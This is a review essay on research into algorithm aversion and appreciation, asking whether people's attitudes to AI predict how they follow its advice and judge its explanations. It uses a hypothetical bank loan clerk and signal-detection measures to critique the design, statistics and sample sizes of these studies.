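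The survey by Schepman and Rodway also shows that disliking AI differs from being uncomfortable with technology. Their respondents completed an older questionnaire, the Technology Readiness Index, part of which measures discomfort as a user, such as feeling that systems aren't designed for ordinary people. Scores on this part correlated only at 0.20 with hopes about AI and 0.27 with worries about it. Optimism about technology in general correlated much more strongly with both, at 0.58 and 0.44.

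### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey popularized the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper of that name. In most of their experiments, people used details from business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had first seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, chose it less often than people who hadn't, even when they had seen it outperform the human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025) similarly reports that people often expect near-perfect performance from an algorithm and lose trust quickly when it errs, but more readily excuse the same mistake in a person.

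A loan clerk would see the model's wrong approvals but not its wrong refusals. If she reacts like Dietvorst's participants, she will come to distrust the approvals but keep accepting the refusals.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019). They asked people for estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then gave them advice. People moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two papers are compatible because these participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Protte and Mir Djawadi add that experts in a subject tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people, so an experienced clerk may behave differently from an online volunteer.

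Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for a decision tailored to the individual. Across 163 studies with 82,078 participants, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and otherwise preferred humans by 0.50. MIT Sloan gives product sales forecasting as a task where people tend to prefer AI. A clerk might see a loan decision as a similar forecast, while an applicant with an unusual career wants somebody to consider her circumstances.

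The two conditions describe average results and are a poor guide to any one study. In the supplement, Qin and colleagues estimate that 80% of new results from the tasks that should favour AI would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still show a preference for humans. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each task, so the analysis doesn't show that participants' own beliefs about the AI determined their choices. The preference for AI was stronger when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour, which suggests that people may be more willing to praise an algorithm than to use it.

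Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results on consumers and found a mild average aversion to AI (0.21 standard deviations). They argue that this resistance depends heavily on context, changes quickly, and is often an artefact of researchers' methods.

### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university. Participants decided whether each of ten aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, which the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. None of the advice came with an explanation of the aircraft's features.

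The cadets had the same mix of attitudes as the invented clerk. The share who agreed that AI has many beneficial applications exceeded the share who disagreed by 87.7 percentage points among cadets and 72.5 among the public. Cadets were also more worried about AI's dangers and more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. When the researchers combined responses to seven such statements into one trust score from 0 to 1, these differences nearly disappeared, with cadets averaging 0.61 and the public 0.59.

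| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to overreliance than the public and just as prone to algorithm aversion. The finding about overreliance is fairly sound. The percentages are shares of all rounds, and the advice was wrong in about half of them, so when cadets received wrong advice they switched to it roughly 8% of the time, compared with roughly 18% for the public. An analysis that adjusted for age, sex and knowledge of AI gave almost the same figures.

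The figures for aversion probably reflect a counting error. The paper states that they cover only cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but the number of rounds is about what one would expect if they covered every easier round with AI advice. The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so if cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of them all, they rejected nearly nine out of ten correct suggestions. But the cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so they must often have agreed with correct advice from the start. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant changed their answer, and they seem to have counted these agreements as rejections.

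Comparing the AI with the human analyst is a better test of aversion. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, while the public changed theirs in 12.1% and 11.1%. Neither difference was significant, so neither group showed a clear preference. The overall switching rates in the paper's tables are about twice as high, and the paper doesn't explain why. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been through extensive testing. Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, and it would be sensible in real life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

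We can't tell much from this comparison about why cadets resisted wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the reason was military education and training in AI. But the cadets were also much better at the task. The public identified only 52% of the practice aircraft, about as many as they would have by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five aircraft is a rough measure of skill.

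### Whether attitudes predict following advice

Trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice in the aircraft experiment, but the estimate is imprecise. If the researchers standardised the trust scores, as seems likely, the odds of following wrong advice could be anywhere from 15% lower to 35% higher for each standard deviation increase in trust. This range would rule out a strong link but not a modest one.

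In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) used Schepman and Rodway's full attitude scale. They showed 295 people 80 faces, half photographed and half computer-generated, and asked which were real. Each face came with guidance said to be from either an AI or a human, and half of the guidance was wrong. People agreed with 76% of the correct guidance and 43% of the wrong guidance, and the stated source made no significant difference.

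Pearson and colleagues take this as evidence that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it when it was right, but their own baseline suggests otherwise. In an earlier study, people without guidance judged such faces correctly 67% of the time, so participants with guidance would have seemed selective even if they had ignored it.

| | Agreed with right guidance | Agreed with wrong guidance | d′ | c |
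|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if people ignored the guidance | 67% | 33% | 0.88 | 0 |
| Observed | 76% | 43% | 0.87 | −0.26 |

The guidance made people more willing to agree with it, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The paper describes the measure c as a tendency to call faces real, but the researchers calculated it from responses to right and wrong guidance, so it measures how willing people were to agree with the guidance.

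Neither hopes nor worries about AI had a significant effect on c. On this evidence, people who like AI are not generally more willing to follow it. Trust in other people did predict c slightly, and more trusting participants agreed more often. Worries about AI predicted d′, which was 0.15 lower for each point by which a participant worried less. A relaxed participant with a score of 4 would therefore have a d′ about 0.3 lower than a worried one with a score of 2. Hopes had no significant effect on d′.

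How well people did the task may have influenced their attitude to AI, so the link between the two doesn't show that a relaxed attitude makes people careless. Participants completed the attitude scale after the task, and one of the eight worries it lists is that AI systems make many errors. Someone good at judging faces would have noticed that the AI was often wrong, and might have agreed with that statement for this reason. This would also explain why the link was significant among people with AI guidance but not among those with human guidance, although the paper doesn't test whether the two groups differed.

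Stated trust is a better measure when it concerns the system people have just used, as in the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues. A general attitude is probably a worse one, because a clerk's opinion of AI as a whole covers self-driving cars and surveillance as well as loans.

### Faults in measuring attitudes

Kahn and colleagues also asked about trust after the task, so we can't tell from either experiment whether people already held their attitudes or formed them during the task. Asking immediately beforehand is also a problem, because reading twenty statements about AI, some of them about danger and spying, may make people wary. Researchers can avoid both problems by sending out the questionnaire a week or more before the experiment.

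Attitudes measured that early are useful only if they last. In *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI* (2026), Australian adults completed the scale twice, and their answers agreed strongly for 12 of the 20 statements. People over 60 were more positive about AI and less fearful of it than younger adults, whereas a review that Protte and Mir Djawadi cite found older people more averse to algorithms. Because these findings conflict, age is a poor substitute for asking people about their attitudes.

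Some studies use a single statement to save time. The alphas that Schepman and Rodway reported imply a reliability of about 0.38 for a typical statement. If people's true attitudes correlated at 0.30 with how often they follow advice, researchers would expect to find a correlation of about 0.27 using all eight worries but only about 0.18 using one statement, which a small study could easily miss. The choice of statement also affects the result. A researcher would have judged the cadets keener on AI than the public after asking only about its benefits, but more sceptical after asking only about its accuracy.

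The meaning of "AI" has also changed. Schepman and Rodway collected their answers in May 2019, when the news stories they used as examples included a robot news anchor and software that picks football teams. Few of their respondents can have had a chatbot at work. In the aircraft experiment, the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many more people had used a language model. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap doesn't matter because the aircraft task had stayed the same, but this is a better reason to compare the groups' behaviour than their attitudes. Answers would be easier to compare across years if the questionnaire named the product, such as a program that scores loan applications.

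People who are afraid of computers rarely sign up for online experiments. Of the 99 workers who helped to create the AI attitude scale, only one rated themselves below average with computers, and only slightly below. Pearson and colleagues admitted only people with a desktop or laptop computer and a good record on a website for paid studies. Such samples contain plenty of people who dislike AI but hardly anyone who is afraid of computers, so a study that finds no effect of computer anxiety may have had no anxious participants. A bank that wants to know how customers who are nervous about computers read its notices would have to find them in its branches and give them the questions on paper.

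## Testing whether attitudes change how explanations are judged

Once a bank has measured its clerks' attitudes, it can compare them with how the clerks treat the loan model's decisions. Clerks who dislike AI may overrule more of those decisions, either because they are less willing to accept anything the model produces or because they are better at spotting its mistakes. The bank can tell these apart by measuring the clerks' willingness to accept decisions as response bias (c) and their ability to spot mistakes as sensitivity (d′).

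Suppose an averse clerk and a keen one review the model's decisions without explanations.

| Clerk | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averse | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 |
| Keen | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 |

The clerk who is keen on computers accepts more decisions, both right and wrong, than the other clerk does, but the two are equally good at telling them apart.

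If the model is right on 80 of 100 files, the averse clerk accepts about 5 fewer wrong decisions than the keen clerk but rejects 16 more right ones. The averse clerk does less harm overall only if accepting a wrong decision is at least three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

To learn whether attitude affects how well people tell right decisions from wrong ones, a researcher has to show these two clerks both kinds. If the clerks saw only wrong decisions, the researcher would conclude that aversion protects people, and if they saw only right ones, that it makes people reject good advice.

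### An equation for both effects

A *moderator* is a characteristic of the user that changes an explanation's effect. Testing whether attitude is one takes clerks with different attitudes, and files with right and wrong decisions, some with explanations and some without. The researcher can then fit

z(P) = b₀ + b₁R + b₂A + b₃E + b₄RA + b₅RE + b₆AE + b₇RAE

P is the probability that a clerk accepts a decision, and z is the function used to calculate d′. R is ½ for a right decision and −½ for a wrong one. A is 0 for an averse clerk and 1 for a keen one, and E is 0 without an explanation and 1 with one. With these values, for averse clerks who see no explanation, b₀ is −c and b₁ is d′. The other terms describe how −c and d′ differ for keen clerks and for clerks who see an explanation.

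| Term | What it tests |
|---|---|
| b₂A | Whether keen clerks are readier to accept decisions that come without explanations |
| b₄RA | Whether keen clerks are better or worse at telling right from wrong without explanations |
| b₃E | Whether explanations make averse clerks readier to accept |
| b₅RE | Whether explanations improve averse clerks' discernment |
| b₆AE | Whether explanations change keen clerks' readiness more than averse clerks' |
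| b₇RAE | Whether explanations change keen clerks' discernment more than averse clerks' |

For the two clerks above, b₂ is 0.59 and b₄ is practically zero. Suppose that explanations make no difference to the averse clerk. If they lead the keen clerk to accept 88% of right decisions and 75% of wrong ones, they have only made her more willing to accept decisions, and b₆ is 0.34. If she instead accepts 85% of right decisions and 55% of wrong ones, they have made her better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, and b₇ is 0.40.

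A study that records agreement without noting which decisions were right has no R in its equation, so it can't separate these outcomes. If the model is right 80% of the time, the keen clerk's overall agreement would rise from 77% to 85% in one case and to 79% in the other. Either result would look as if the explanation made keen people agree more.

The equation also works for judgements of the explanations themselves. P is then the probability that a clerk accepts a notice as true, R records whether the notice is faithful to the model, and b₄ indicates whether attitude is associated with the ability to recognise a faithful explanation.

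### Why interactions need large samples

Terms that multiply two or more letters are *interactions*, and they take far more data to estimate than the effect of an explanation alone. Suppose each of N people produces one d′, and these values have a standard deviation of s. If half the people see explanations, the difference between the halves has a standard error of 2s/√N. To find out whether explanations help keen people more than averse ones, the researcher has to split each half by attitude and compare the effect of explanations in the two attitude groups. With four groups of N/4, the difference between those effects has a standard error of 4s/√N. This is twice as large, so she needs four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size, and sixteen times as many to detect an effect half as large.

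In the experiment with Indian exam questions, detecting a difference of 0.4 in d′ between two groups would have taken about 160 people. Showing that explanations raise d′ by 0.4 more in keen people than in averse ones would take about 640, and showing that they raise it by 0.2 more would take about 2,560. These figures assume that half the participants are averse. If only one in ten is, the required sample rises from 640 to nearly 1,800. Measuring attitude with a single statement that has a reliability of 0.38, the figure estimated earlier for a typical item about AI, would require about 2.6 times as many people.

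*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a real example of the b₅ term. In this experiment, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, which was significant, and acceptance of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was not. A direct test found no significant difference between the two changes (p = 0.387), and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. On the scale of the statistical model, the standard error was 0.087 for the change with right advice and 0.165 for the difference between the changes. The researchers would have needed about ten times as much data for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one they observed, and even more if they had split the participants by attitude.

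### Discomfort with technology and added text

*The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether attitude and explanation interact. About 225 American adults looked at 60 blurred photographs of everyday objects, each with a label from a simulated classifier, and rated their agreement with each label from 1 to 7. The label was right for 48 of the photographs. One group saw only the label, such as "This is a trophy." A second group also saw an empty reason, "because it looks like a trophy", and a third saw the label with a meaningful reason, mentioning a gold-coloured cup and a white square base.

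The researchers took the meaningful reasons from features that 60 other people had used to recognise the objects. When a label was wrong, the reason described the object named by the label. For example, a trophy that the classifier called a medal came with a reason about a ribbon.

People who were less comfortable with technology agreed more when they saw no explanation than when they saw either kind. The statistical model's interaction with comfort was 0.27 for meaningful reasons (standard error 0.10) and 0.21 for empty ones (0.08). A positive number means that explanations raised agreement more, or lowered it less, among people who were more comfortable with technology. More neurotic people, who tend to experience more unpleasant emotions, responded worse to both kinds of explanation. The paper reports six such interactions, and only the one between comfort and meaningful reasons could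 remain statistically significant after a correction for six tests.

The difference between 0.27 and 0.21 is too small to show that comfort affected how people responded to the content of a reason. Less comfortable people seem to have reacted to added text of any kind. Pias and colleagues suggest that too much information can overwhelm some users, but "because it looks like a trophy" is only six words long and unlikely to overwhelm anyone.

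The lower agreement might have reflected good judgement. Someone who reads about a ribbon but can't find one in the blurred picture has a reason to reject the label. The results don't show whether this happened, because the researchers did not separate agreement with right labels from agreement with wrong ones. But the empty reasons had nearly the same effect while giving readers nothing to check, which makes good judgement a less likely cause.

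The measure of comfort was one statement, "Operating and using everyday technology is easy for me." The statement is about ease of use, so a programmer who detests AI would agree with it. The participants also volunteered online for pay, so those classed as less comfortable may have been only slightly less comfortable than the rest.

Pias and colleagues conclude that designers should not give explanations to people with high neuroticism and low comfort with technology. This recommendation treats agreement with the labels as the aim, although one label in five was wrong. It would also be a bad policy for a bank, which would withhold reasons from the customers least at ease with its systems, even though they have the same right to an explanation as everyone else.

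### Prior trust and higher ratings

An experiment on self-driving cars comes closer to testing this, because it measured trust beforehand and varied the accuracy of the explanations. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of simulated drives. Each person saw nine scenes in three versions, and the car drove the same way in every version of a scene. One version's explanation was accurate, another's described the car's action correctly but gave the wrong reason, and the third's got both wrong.

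Wrong explanations lowered every rating, including confidence in the car's driving, even though the driving had not changed. The misplaced boxes on photographs of cats and dogs similarly lowered opinions of a classifier. People with more prior trust in self-driving cars gave higher ratings. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) also reports this experiment and gives correlations with prior trust of 0.52 for comfort, 0.51 for confidence in the car, 0.49 for satisfaction with the explanations and 0.30 for reliance.

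Each of these correlations uses a person's average rating across accurate and wrong explanations. A trusting passenger could have a high average because she overlooked the errors, or because she rated everything a point higher but marked the errors down as much as anyone else. The researchers could check this with their existing ratings by comparing each passenger's prior trust with how far her ratings fell after wrong explanations. They would have to allow for the limits of the rating scale, since ratings that start near the top can fall further than those that start near the bottom.

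Even a clear answer would apply to conditions in which explanations are unusually easy to judge. The passengers could see the road and saw each scene three times, so they could compare the explanations with the scene and with one another, neither of which a loan applicant can do.

The experiment is also relevant to the previous section's concern that answers to a questionnaire given after a task may be influenced by the task itself. Two thirds of the explanations were wrong, yet people's general trust in self-driving cars was much the same afterwards. The only significant change was that they felt they understood the reasons for such cars' decisions less well. This is some reassurance about studies that measure attitudes at the end, though answers to questions about AI in general might be affected differently.

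In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) also measured attitude first, asking participants about their trust in technology before they read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone. These systems choose their actions from explicit goals, beliefs and preferences, so a program can read the reasons directly from the plan, and the explanations were faithful. One group received a full explanation of each action, another received a *contrastive* explanation, which covers only why the system did one thing instead of another, and the third received none.

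Among the 104 people in the analysis, prior trust in technology correlated at 0.52 with trust in the robot and 0.38 with trust in the drone, so it accounted for about 27% of the variation in trust in the robot and 14% in trust in the drone. Both correlations may be partly due to some people tending to tick high numbers on any questionnaire. Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to different questions about trust were inconsistent, which may have strengthened the correlations.

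Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, but neither differed significantly from no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. So an explanation can lower confidence even among people who weren't selected for being uncomfortable with technology.

Winikoff did not test whether prior trust changed the effect of the explanations, and the groups of 34 or 35 people would have been too small for such a test. If prior trust correlated at 0.52 with trust in the robot in one group, the correlation in another would have to be below about 0.1 for the difference to be statistically significant. The study also included no faulty explanation, so it could not show whether sceptics would notice one.

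### Experiments without an attitude scale

Explanations might make people who avoid algorithms more willing to use them. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, adapting an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues. They asked 280 people to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. About half saw charts of how the weather and the time affected a model's predictions. Each prediction was the sum of these effects, so the charts showed exactly how the model worked.

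In four of the six groups, participants had to decide at the start whether to use the model. Of those who had seen the charts, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who hadn't. The difference was not significant, but this doesn't show that charts make no difference, because with 180 people the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bicycles had a clearer effect, raising the share who chose the model from 51.1% to 73.9%.

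Refusing the model was usually a mistake. Sixty-eight people predicted rentals more accurately than the model did, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions. But the experiment measured aversion only by whether people refused the model, so the researchers can't say whether the charts would affect people who dislike algorithms differently from people who don't. Everyone was also offered the same fairly good model, so greater use would not have shown better judgement.

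The charts may have reduced people's errors slightly. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need 1,289 people for a 95% chance of detecting an effect that small. If the effect differed by half its size between people averse to computers and people keen on them, detecting that difference would take more than 20,000 people, by the arithmetic above.

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) found very few differences between users. The 149 participants answered questions about their age, gender, personality and experience with AI, then spent up to 20 minutes checking online comments that a classifier had marked as toxic or not, with LIME highlighting the ten most important words in each. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system and answered 12 questions about how it worked.

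Only age and openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, predicted how well people understood the system. Older people and more open people scored lower. Someone 30 years older scored about 1.7 points lower out of 15. Some questions were about the on-screen controls, so older people may have had more trouble with the interface than with the explanations. How well people thought they understood the system was almost unrelated to how well they actually understood it (a correlation of 0.01).

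Nimmo and colleagues question whether designers should tailor explanations to fine details of a user's character. Their results give fair reason to doubt that personality matters, but provide little evidence about attitudes, which the researchers did not measure. The results also can't show that experience is irrelevant, because no participant rated their own experience above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the same kind of explanation, so the experiment can't show whether anybody would have responded differently to a bad one.

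### Attitude and telling right from wrong

Only Pearson and colleagues' study of real and computer-generated faces has tested anything like b₄, the link between attitude and discernment. They found that d′ was lower among people who worried less about AI. It fell by 0.15 for each point on the scale overall and by 0.19 with AI guidance, but the fall was not significant with human guidance. They suggest that AI may be "uniquely placed" to change people's ability to make decisions.

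This is the same mistake as concluding that explanations help because they significantly raised acceptance of right advice but not of wrong advice. The two published figures imply a fall of roughly 0.11 with human guidance. This differs from 0.19 by 0.08, with a standard error of about 0.10, so the difference could easily be chance. If people with a relaxed view of AI do worse even when the guidance comes from a person, too much faith in AI can't be the whole explanation, and they may just be worse at judging faces.

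Pearson and colleagues also asked people how much they had used the guidance. Allowing for their answers reduced the link with attitude only slightly, to 0.13, which suggests that relaxed participants did not do worse merely because they relied on the guidance more. But people reported their use inaccurately. Those who said they always used the guidance agreed with it on only 50 of the 80 faces.

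No explanations came with the guidance, so the study can't estimate any of the terms that contain E.

### Does aversion protect people?

A clerk who dislikes computers might read a notice more suspiciously and catch a false reason that a colleague who likes them would miss. Or she might dismiss the notice because a computer produced it, and so reject true reasons as well.

Some evidence suggests that distrust makes people check. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the model less made more use of the documents behind its verdicts. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." But this was trust in that particular model, not a lasting attitude, and checking could also have lowered trust, since someone who finds that a document contradicts the model has good reason to trust it less. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*,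 found that people with high prior trust in AI were more susceptible to misleading explanations, although their trust also fell the most when an explanation was misleading.

Attitude also seems to affect people's opinions of a system whatever its explanations are like. People with more prior trust rated the cars, the robot and the drone higher, and less comfortable people responded about equally badly to empty and meaningful reasons. These results are all ratings, however, and attitude made little visible difference when researchers measured whose advice people followed. People's hopes and worries about AI did not predict how readily they agreed with guidance about faces, and trust in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice about aircraft. The averse clerk who rejects more of everything therefore fits people's questionnaire answers better than their behaviour in experiments.

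I give more weight to a general shift in ratings than to protection, because the case for protection depends mostly on one link with d′ that has other plausible causes. Neither reading has been properly tested, since no experiment here measured attitudes beforehand and then asked people to judge faithful and unfaithful explanations that looked equally sensible.

Suppose keen clerks accept 80% of true notices and 63% of false ones. If aversion only makes people less willing to accept notices, averse clerks might accept 60% of true ones and 40% of false ones. If it makes them more discerning, they might accept 78% and 40%. The rate for false notices is the same in both cases, so only the rate for true notices could distinguish them.

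A large experiment of this kind would still not show whether attitude caused any difference in judgment, because researchers can't assign people a lifelong dislike of computers. Clerks who dislike computers may also be older or know less about AI. In the experiment with self-driving cars, people who knew more about the technology also trusted it more. Spillner and colleagues found that people without experience of AI followed explained advice almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A researcher who had measured only attitude might have attributed this to attitude instead. A bank could use such results to decide which clerks need more help with false notices, but not to predict what would happen if it persuaded clerks to like the model.
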